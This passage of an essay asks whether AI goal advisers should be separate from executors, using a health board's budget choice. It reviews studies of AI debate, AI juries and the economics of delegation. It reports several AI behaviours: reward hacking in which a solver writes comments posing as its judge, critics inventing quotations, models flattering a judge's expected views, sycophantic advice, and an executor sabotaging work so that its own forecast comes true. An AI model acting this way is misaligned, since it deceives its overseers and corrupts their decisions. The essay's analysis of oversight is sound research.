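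Carro and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.5 would have been right if people had just asked it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared people's accuracy with a model's. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, along with a language model that they said was right most of the time. The model got 75% of the questions right and the people got 71%, so the people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

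Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, which was 73% compared with 69% for the rest. In an unplanned analysis, however, it did make them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. For a health board, hearing both sides may therefore add little when the adviser is right but offer some protection when the adviser is biased or mistaken.

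### Debates with AI judges

A busy board might want a third AI system to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges and got mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

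*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such differences. One AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this form of debate with open consultancy, the tougher test. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

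Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where it failed, the judge checked much less after hearing a critic and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A health board might therefore get most of the value of a debate if one adviser recommends a goal and another criticises it once.

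Advisers that disagree could also cooperate. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models looked for the particular premise or step they disagreed on, and could change their positions. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. On average, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure, 49.2% after a debate, and 57.0% after reading the two models' separate arguments.

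But always trusting the stronger of the two models would have scored 64.6%. The models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in over 99% of cases, so that judge contributed almost nothing. The method also assumes that the models are honest, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the models can settle on the same wrong answer. If the health board's advisers worked this way, they would choose the goal between themselves and the board would approve it.

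### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, but none of these experiments did. Researchers at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini model solved maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model, the judge, scored the solutions without seeing the right answers. With no critic, the solver soon learned reward hacking, or earning high scores without doing the task well. For example, it wrote comments posing as the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time, and its scores rose as its accuracy fell.

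In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held steady instead of declining. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers.

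With no length limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

Rewards also overrode instructions. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to nitpick them. Solvers they told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones. Prompting an adviser to argue fairly may therefore achieve little if its training rewarded it for winning.

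### When there is no answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The health board has no known answer to check against when it decides whether 9,000 operations matter more than 3,000 years of life. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from ones that are merely plausible or flattering.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. To find out what four models believed, they asked each question repeatedly and in different words, and dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently. Before some debates, they described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model and let the model choose a side. The models often argued for the view they expected the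 judge to hold instead of their own.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues see the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that Haiku tended to pick the side it already favoured, and that this was probably often the side the debaters believed in. Haiku picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, no matter which models were arguing, and language models share many opinions, as they share many errors. The researchers didn't measure Haiku's views beforehand, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

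Researchers can count how often a judge's verdicts on factual questions are right, but a verdict on a question about goals shows only which side the judge preferred after hearing those particular arguments. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 study because a change of mind on such questions wouldn't show that anyone's judgement had improved.

If the board itself is the judge, it can authorise a goal by choosing it, so its verdict doesn't have to be a guess. The debate has succeeded if the members understood what they were choosing between. An AI judge can't authorise a goal, so its verdict is only more advice about goals, from a system that may have favoured one side before the debate began.

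The board can still check whether a verdict depends on the debaters' skill or speaking order. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o3 won over 70% of its debates even though each model argued both sides, and when debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker nearly always had an advantage. So the board could hold the debate twice, with the advisers swapping sides, and have them submit their statements simultaneously. If the vote follows the better debater instead of the goal, the members should probably disregard it. They could also vote again a month later. If a goal fails these tests, the debate gives very little reason to adopt it, and even a goal that passes may be a poor one.

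### Biased juries and tangled arguments

Debaters, even unsophisticated ones, can learn to exploit a judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. Even in the very simple mathematical debates that Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a debater can have reason to confuse the judge or stall. Word limits and simultaneous statements help against some tricks, but they don't change the judge's initial beliefs.

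One reply is to use a jury, in the hope that different people's biases will partly cancel out. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. The health board is already a jury of this kind, so its members could vote privately and record how confident they are before they discuss the debate.

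Juries of AI judges work less well. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues got no reliable gain from expanding panels from three judges to seven. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies. Those judges also had varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

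A judge may also defer to whatever the AI says. Hearing both sides seems to weaken this. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants moved about a third less towards the model's answer, measured in log-odds, when they had read arguments for both answers. But this protects a board only when its advisers disagree, and models that share an error won't disagree about it.

An adviser's argument can be wrong but too complicated for its opponent to refute. For example, an adviser might defend screening with a model that has 100 assumptions, one of them wrong. The other adviser may be fairly sure that the result is too good to be true but unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator says how likely each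 of these is to be true, without having to find the false one. If the estimator gives 100 independent assumptions a 99% chance each, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. To win, the prover must pick an estimate and show that it is wrong. The two then argue about that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check.

The same arithmetic can work against an honest prover. If each of 100 assumptions really has a 99.9% chance of holding, there is a 90% chance that they all hold, but hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only if the conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in the estimates. A forecast for a screening programme could easily fail that requirement, so the board might do better to ask both advisers for arguments with fewer steps.

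### Waiting lists against screening

Suppose the health board has two advisers debate which of two goals to pursue. The advisers will have no part in carrying out either goal, and their training never rewarded them for what boards went on to achieve. Staff assign the sides, because if the advisers chose, both might pick the goal the board seems to like.

The adviser for waiting lists points out that 9,000 people could have their operations within a year, and that the screening forecast assumes 80% attendance when the last programme got 55%. The adviser for screening accepts this. If the benefit falls in proportion, screening would add about 2,060 years of life instead of 3,000. The screening adviser then claims that many people on the list no longer want their operations. Staff can check both the attendance figures and this claim. By the end, much of the remaining disagreement is about whether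 relief from pain now matters more than longer lives later, and neither adviser can prove the other wrong about that.

A vote for one side would bury most of this. The advisers could instead finish with a map of their disagreements and no winner.

| Point | Adviser for waiting lists | Adviser for screening | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at screening | 55% | 55%, after correction | Already agreed |
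| People who still want their operation | 9,000 | 6,500 | Phoning a sample of the list |
| Time before screening saves lives | At least 10 years | About 5 years | Results from other regions, in part |
| Less pain now or longer lives later | Less pain now | Longer lives later | The board's vote |

Jiang and colleagues' procedure could produce such a map if it stopped once the models had found their cruxes, before they tried to agree. But a debate without a winner lacks the reward that makes debaters look for each other's mistakes. Developers could instead reward an adviser for each factual error it finds in the other's case, once someone has confirmed it, and leave the value questions unscored.

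Two opposed advisers also cover only the two goals they defend. Neither gains anything by mentioning other goals, such as clinics in the poorest districts or care for the dying, so whoever picks the two sides has already narrowed the board's choice. The board could add an adviser for each of the other goals, or one whose only task is to propose goals that nobody has defended.

Suppose the booking system argues for waiting lists. Its bias matters less than it would in ordinary goal advice, because advocates are supposed to be one-sided and the board also hears the other side. The bigger problem is that its opponent can't check much of what it says, because the booking system holds the booking data and some of its claims are about its own future work. If it predicts that it could fill only half of the screening appointments, no past record can refute that. If the board chose screening anyway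 and had the same system run it, the system could make its prediction come true by doing the job badly. Training that rewarded it for accurate predictions would give it a reason to do so.

The board would lose useful knowledge if it shut the booking system out of the debate. It could instead let both advisers see the same data and question the system, which would argue for neither goal. The system's answers could still favour the waiting-list goal, so the board should give most weight to any that count against that goal.

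## What separation costs

A system that has run a hospital's surgery bookings for a year has records of which surgeons overrun, which patients turn down Saturdays, and how many people on the waiting list have already paid for their operation elsewhere. A separate adviser starts without this information. Even if it is unbiased, it may give worse advice than a slightly biased system with more information.

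### Lost information

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) considers a principal whose expert knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can ask for advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. Dessein showed that letting the expert decide is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

In the cheap-talk game, the booking system wants to spend b more of the £20 million on waiting lists than the best share, ω. If it sets the share itself, it overspends by b every time. Measured as the average squared miss, the board's loss is

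b²

If the board keeps the decision, it learns only which of N intervals the best share is in, and picks the middle. In an interval of length L the average squared miss is L²/12, and the loss over all of them comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With two or more intervals, (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term alone is at least b². Letting the system decide is therefore better than acting on its advice whenever that advice contains any information. Even when b is too large for the advice to be informative, letting the system decide is better until b reaches about 0.29.

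The board does badly because it can't promise to take the advice at face value. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) makes the general point that delegation allows more outcomes than advice does, because the listener's incentives no longer limit them.

Now suppose there is also a separate adviser with no stake in the outcome and no inside knowledge. Its estimates are right on average but typically miss by 10 points (an error variance of 0.01), and the board simply follows them.

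| Who sets the share | Loss at b = 0.04 | Loss at b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| The board, on the booking system's advice | 0.0132 | 0.0352 |
| The booking system | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| The board, on the neutral adviser's estimate | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

At b = 0.12 the neutral adviser is the best choice. At b = 0.04 the board would do better to let the booking system decide, since the system would overspend by £800,000 while the neutral adviser would typically be off by £2 million. The neutral adviser is the best choice whenever its error variance, here 0.01, is below b², so whenever b is above 0.1. The 0.01 is invented, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is for real systems.

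Letting the booking system set the share also gives it the power to authorise, which goes beyond combining advice and execution. A board that wants to keep the decision can choose only between the first and third rows, where the neutral adviser does better at both levels of bias. The booking system's advice would be better only if b were below about 0.03. Dessein's result is therefore a better argument against having the board vote than against having a separate adviser.

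It is not a very good argument against the vote either, at least for AI, because it requires the board to know b and b to be small. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that models like Dessein's assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Suppose the board believes that b is 0.04, but there is a 5% chance that the system would put all £20 million into waiting lists whatever the need. The expected loss from letting the system decide rises from 0.0016 to about 0.018, which is higher than the neutral adviser's.

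The bias may also change with circumstances. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026), which uses the formula above for the loss from advice, describes spending agencies that want higher budgets than the treasury does, especially when the economy is doing well. An agency's account of local needs is therefore least credible when there is the most money to spend.

Harm must also be bounded. The worst outcome in the model is a badly divided budget, and the board can limit that with a cap. If b is 0.12, forbidding the system to spend more than 88% on waiting lists lowers the loss from 0.0144 to 0.0121. But a cap doesn't protect against harms that the model leaves out. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, so a board that can't rule out an extreme conflict has a good reason to keep its veto.

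Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, on learning the agent's beliefs and values, it would come to share them almost entirely. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement, if the agent knows sufficiently more than the principal. The health board could reasonably let the system choose appointment times while keeping the choice between waiting lists and screening for itself.

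Advice also tends to work better in practice than theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had 466 people play managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three of them and opposite projects in the fourth. Managers could ask for advice and then decide, or let the worker choose, with the option of ruling out some projects first. They kept the decision 63% to 71% of the time. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and usually lied when they didn't. When the researchers imposed either advice or delegation, managers earned significantly more with advice at the middle of three levels of conflict, and earnings did not differ significantly at the other two.

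The language models that played the cheap-talk game revealed even more, so a board that knew b would do better to ask them than to delegate, but b is, again, hard to know.

*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) showed that Dessein's result reverses if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. Suppose b is 0.12 and the expert can see only which quarter of the range ω falls in. If ω is in the second quarter, whose middle is 37.5%, the expert prefers 49.5%. That is 12 points from the middle of the second quarter and 13 from the middle of the third, so the expert tells the truth. The board's loss drops to 0.0052, a little over a third of the loss from delegation. This favours separation, because a separate adviser could work from deliberately coarse data, while a booking system needs detailed records to make bookings.

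Separation can also affect what an expert chooses to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* finds that an expert who will make the decision learns only which decision he himself would prefer. One who can only advise may have a reason to gather facts useful to both sides, because the decision-maker discounts self-serving advice. However, *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that giving an agent control of one of two linked activities can improve its advice on the other. A system that runs the bookings might therefore give franker advice about the budget than one that controls nothing.

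### Ends that change along the way

A separate adviser could learn much of this from the booking records. But some of what an AI learns by carrying out a goal is about the goal itself. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that people can't settle what to aim for first and look for means afterwards. In his view, they form an aim because something is wrong, and the aim is a rough plan for fixing it. So they have to judge the aim as they would a tool, by whether it fixes the problem and what they have to give up for it, and they find out both by trying. Once they achieve the aim, the result becomes one of the conditions they have to live with next.

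Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic tale about the origin of roast pork to argue that ends have no value separate from the means. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover that the meat is delicious, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. This is foolish because the value of the dinner can't be judged apart from the loss of the house burned to cook it.

Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), explained how such revision can be rational and not just a change of taste. He argued that people reason about ends by specifying them, against the view that reason can only find means to an end. They add detail about when, how and for whom, making sure that achieving the detailed version still counts as achieving the original. They also check how well the result fits with everything else they care about, and sometimes the fit is so poor that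 they have to give up the original end. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he applied this to government. Legislatures pass laws with vague and conflicting aims, so the agencies that carry them out have to reason about ends, and he wanted the public involved in that reasoning.

Suppose that after three months of phoning patients, the health authority's booking system has learned that many of them mind the uncertainty more than the wait. They can't plan a holiday or arrange care for a parent until they have a date. A better goal might be to give everyone a firm date within two weeks, even if the list shrinks more slowly. An adviser with only the monthly totals would see the list shrinking on schedule and recommend carrying on.

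An AI that carries out a goal learns mostly about that goal, though. After a year of running the bookings, it knows a lot about waiting lists and has learned nothing about screening. That knowledge helps a board refine its current goal, but is much less useful for comparing that goal with one it hasn't tried. If the same AI also advises on goals, it may therefore favour the existing one simply because it knows more ways to improve it, even if its training never rewarded it for reaching easy targets.

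The obvious remedy is for the executor to report to the adviser every quarter on unexpected results, patients' complaints, and the trade-offs it had settled without asking. These reports would take little effort, and they would include the discovery about dates if the executor judged it worth mentioning.

But the reports let the executor's bias back in. The executor is now the informed party with an interest in the answer, and the adviser has taken the board's place as the listener. Being neutral doesn't help the adviser much here. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give the best result that any neutral go-between can achieve when everything it knows comes from the biased party and the board is free to ignore it. The board's loss is then

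b(1 − b)/3

An adviser that knows only what the executor tells it is hardly worth having. When the executor's bias, b, is 0.04, the board's expected loss is 0.0128 with such an adviser and 0.0132 when the board listens to the executor directly. At b = 0.12, the loss is 0.0352 either way.

The adviser needs evidence of its own, which it could get by listening to a random sample of calls or phoning some patients itself. Either would bring it closer to the work, but needn't bring back the conflict of interest, provided developers still don't reward the advice for how the bookings turn out. New Zealand's split between policy and delivery made coordination harder, but two AI systems can share records and still be rewarded separately.

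### Goals without reasons

Information also gets lost in the other direction. Suppose the board votes for shorter waiting lists and a wave of flu then closes half the wards. The booking system has to decide which operations to keep. It should keep the hip repairs if the board wanted to relieve pain, or the operations for patients who have waited longest if the board was worried about a government fine for waits of more than a year. The target is the same in both cases, and an executor that has only the target will probably keep the quickest operations, which shorten the list fastest.

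The board can easily avoid much of this problem by writing down its reasons and passing them to the executor with the goal. But no statement of reasons covers everything, and somebody has to weigh the reasons when they conflict. GRACE's therapy assistant failed its patient because nobody had yet written a rule about harm. To handle that case, an executor would need some understanding of what the rules are for, and perhaps some concern for the patient. An executor with those qualities has most of what a goal adviser needs, which is the argument for having one system do both jobs.

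Anthropic has developed this line of thought furthest, in the document it uses to shape the character of its Claude models. An earlier version listed separate principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In January 2026, the company published a much longer version that explains why it wants Claude to act in certain ways (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgement rather than follow a checklist. It gives reasons because Anthropic wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

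A model taught only what to do may behave unpredictably in cases its instructions didn't cover. Anthropic thinks a model taught the reasons can apply them to new situations. A model can also generalise badly from a narrow rule. If it is trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, it may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

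The constitution also considers an AI with no values of its own, which conforms only to what an outside source directs. Anthropic grants that such an AI might be less likely to resist human control, but worries that if the AI ever stopped conforming, it would have no other reason to behave well. An executor that takes every goal from an adviser and has no view about any of them would be close to such an AI.

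Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a system somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate. In Claude's constitution, it accepts that firm rules make more sense when errors would be very serious, when judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a fixed commitment would encourage manipulation, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, welcomes the document's openness about conflicts between values, but argues that choosing broad standards over clear rules has implications well beyond drafting style. For a health board, one implication is that an auditor can easily check whether a system broke a rule, but can only argue about whether it showed good judgement.

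All of this supports giving the executor reasons and decent values, but it doesn't show that the executor should also be the adviser. The authority could run two systems that both understand why the board wants shorter lists, and the executor would cope with the flu just as well. A second system would add little if the board were certain that the first had good values. Otherwise, a hidden flaw in a single system would affect both the board's goals and how the system pursues them, and the system's advice would tend to make its execution look right.

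An executor with judgement can also drift from the target it was given. Even if it correctly decides that the target no longer serves the board's purpose, it has no authority to replace it. The reasons it receives should help it notice such cases and raise them.

### Speed and competition

Waiting for advice and voting on it both take time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems confined to giving information will lose out to systems that act. The argument is partly economic, because a person who must approve every step slows everything down. It is also that agents can become more intelligent, because they choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, and learn from what happens, while a tool is limited to what people give it. Branwen expects agents to be both more intelligent and more useful,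 so people who start with a tool will keep finding reasons to turn it into an agent.

An AI that only gives advice may recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A health board that asks its adviser how to shorten waiting lists could get this answer even if the system has no interest in power.

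One objection to Branwen is that models get most of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed body of text, so tools could be as intelligent as agents. This objection has become less convincing as developers train their leading models more heavily on tasks. But Branwen's argument applies mainly to AI that only advises. An authority with a separate adviser still has an executor that acts and learns all day. It loses some speed when the two systems have to communicate, and perhaps some performance if the developer limits what the adviser learns from, as MONA does.

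Researchers have measured the drawbacks of dividing work between AI agents, though not for goal advice. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and a matched amount of computation. In the team design closest to an adviser and an executor, one agent divides up the work, assigns it to others and checks their results.

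On financial analysis, where several agents could look into regulatory filings and news at once, this design scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent, an improvement of 81%. On web research and office tasks it made almost no difference. It did 19% worse on tasks in a computer terminal and 50% worse on planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the team, only the third agent did anything necessary. The first researched the recipe, which took one search, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could see.

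Central checking helped contain mistakes. Teams without a checker amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times, measured by the extra work errors caused as they spread. Failure rates differed much less, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and today's can do far more alone, so teams would probably gain less on the same tasks now.

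Adding agents doesn't reliably solve this. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews work in which the gains from larger teams level off or turn into losses, and attributes this to repetitive output, too little variety and coordination overhead.

These figures matter less for goal advice than they seem to. The agents in the experiments passed work back and forth throughout a task, whereas a board might consult its adviser a few times a year. The crafting team failed because it divided up a single sequence of steps. But choosing between screening and waiting lists is already a separate job from booking a cataract operation, and the board votes after the first and before the second.

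Separation slows the work more if the executor has to stop for advice. Suppose it makes 1,000 bookings a day and 2% of them raise a question about goals. An AI adviser could answer those 20 questions in minutes, but a board that meets once a month would find about 600 waiting. How much the delay matters also depends on the principal. A slow health authority is unlikely to lose many patients to a faster one, because they can't easily move, but a trading firm or an army that pauses for advice may lose to one that doesn't.

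### A bad result with two authors

At the end of the year the waiting list is short, but hundreds of people with bad hips can no longer walk. The adviser's developer says that shorter lists were a reasonable goal and the booking system pursued it stupidly. The booking system's developer says that it did exactly what the board asked. Both may be right if the mistake was in the handover, which neither company was responsible for. The adviser may have assumed that any sensible booking system would put severe pain first, while the booking system assumed that the goal would have mentioned pain if it mattered.

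People sometimes divide decisions to avoid blame. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that delegation can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite several experiments on this. In one, by Bartling and Fischbacher, people could split some money unfairly or leave the choice to someone else. When the other person chose the unfair split, the losers mostly punished that person and largely spared the one who had delegated the choice. A manager who wanted the list cut by any means might likewise be glad to have two systems to blame.

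The board also shares responsibility for the decision, since it voted. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an old distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority even though managers still approve everything. Board members would then be accountable for a choice they had hardly made.

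Fault is not much easier to assign when one system does both jobs. There is a single company to sue, but there may be no record that separates the goal from the system's interpretation of it, in which case nobody can tell whether the advice or the execution was at fault. Two systems have to pass something between them, and the authority can require that it be a written document. The document could state the goal, the reasons for it, the forecasts behind it and the harms to avoid, and the executor could add how it understood each of these before it started work.

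Auditors could then run two tests that are impossible with people. They could rerun the adviser on the records it had in January and see whether it still recommended the same goal. They could also give the executor a version of the document that mentioned pain, and check in a simulation whether the patients with bad hips still ended up at the back of the queue. If those patients moved up, the handover was at fault, and the authority would need to have named someone in advance to answer for it.

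## Who decides between advice and action

The health board's vote is the only step between the adviser's recommendation and the executor's first booking. If the board approves every recommendation, the adviser in effect decides what the executor does, even if the two systems come from rival companies and never exchange a message.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) explained how one person can have real authority, or effective control over a decision, while another keeps the formal right to make it. In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who finds out chooses the best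 one. A boss who doesn't will accept the subordinate's recommendation, because it probably beats doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the decision with probability

(1 − E)e

and the boss's expected benefit, leaving aside the cost of finding out, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is what the best project is worth to the boss, and α (alpha) is the share of B that the boss gets from the subordinate's favourite.

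Suppose that one time in ten the health board works out the best goal for itself, and that the adviser does so nine times in ten. The adviser then chooses the goal 81% of the time and the board 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows the best goal and nothing changes. The board gets about 75% of the best possible benefit for very little work if α is 0.8, but about 34% if α is 0.3, and the minutes would look the same in both cases.

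The board also has less reason to check as the adviser improves. Each extra unit of checking is worth (1 − αe)B to the board. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6B when the adviser knows the answer half the time, but only 0.28B when it knows nine times in ten. So a board that thinks highly of its adviser can sensibly check less, but then it has no way to find out whether α is 0.8.

In a company, there is a good argument for letting this happen. Subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so their effort (e) falls as the boss's effort (E) rises, and a boss who checks everything may end up with staff who bring no ideas. This argument hardly applies to an AI adviser, which will do the same analysis next year however often the board overruled it this year. The exception is an adviser whose developer keeps training it on whether boards accept its advice, because it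 would learn to recommend what they accept.

### How far AI advice moves people

An adviser has real authority only if people follow it, and experiments disagree about how much they do.

In November 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reported an experiment with 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with a human adviser, and some got no advice. They rated the chatbot far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and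 £30.40 with no advice.

The chatbot may have had little effect because it hardly pushed people. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. So it seems to have adjusted its advice towards what people already planned. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect, such as a drop in donations of as much as £10.

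Other studies did find that AI advice influences people's judgements. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and each participant read one of these arguments before answering. Their judgements tended to follow the argument they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

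Advice can sway people even when real money is at stake. In *Corrupted by algorithms?*, Leib and colleagues (2024) let participants earn more by lying about a die roll. Advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. Money was also at stake in economic games that Babin and Chauhan (2026) studied, where human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

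A better explanation is that the researchers fixed the direction of the advice in the moral dilemmas and the die-roll study, as Salvi and colleagues did when they told a chatbot to promote certain books. In the donation experiment, the chatbot could give any advice, and it mostly told people what they wanted to hear. Advice is also more likely to sway people when it gives them an excuse for something they already want to do, as the advice to lie did.

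The donation result is therefore little reassurance to a health board if training has given its adviser a consistent bias. Board members also know much less about their decision than the donors did, because anyone can judge what £97 is worth to them, while the board depends on the adviser for most of its forecasts.

### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust-handoff, people rely on an AI not to harm them even though it could. In a decision-handoff, they let it decide, either formally or by approving whatever it recommends. The essay compares the second to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. A commenter suggested adding "epistemic handoff", in which, for example, a president makes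 every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings.

At the health authority, the two kinds of handoff can involve different systems. The booking system controls £20 million and the patient lists, so the board has to trust it. The adviser has no access to either, but it may be making the board's decisions. If one system did both jobs, it would have the board's trust and make its decisions, and nobody else would be able to notice if it misused that position.

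Evidence that a system deserves trust doesn't show that it should make the decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a nonprofit choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and willing to obey every order, yet lead the organisation in a direction its board never wanted, because the candidate has different values or is more willing to take risks. Similarly, an adviser that never lies could still give less weight to the poorest districts than the board does.

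Another commenter thought the idea of a trust-handoff was hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they acted together, but nobody would say that its shareholders had handed over trust at a particular moment. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how far power is concentrated in one AI. Those are probably better questions for an auditor, since the answers come in degrees. But the distinction between handing over trust and handing over decisions is still useful, because people can agree that humans should keep deciding and still give AI systems enough access to do great harm. The essay predicts that leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late, keeping people in the loop after they have started to get in the way.

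### An obedient executor

One position is that people should make the decisions, with AI advising them and then carrying out what they decide. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, is a good example of the last part. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), it will guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

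THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the booking system could meet its target only by illegitimately removing patients from the list, it would have to miss the target.

Rules like these protect a board that knows what it wants much more than one that approves everything. If the board approves whatever the adviser proposes, an executor that faithfully carries out the board's votes is carrying out the adviser's choices. A careless vote also does more damage when the executor reliably obeys it.

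### Handing decisions to reflective AI

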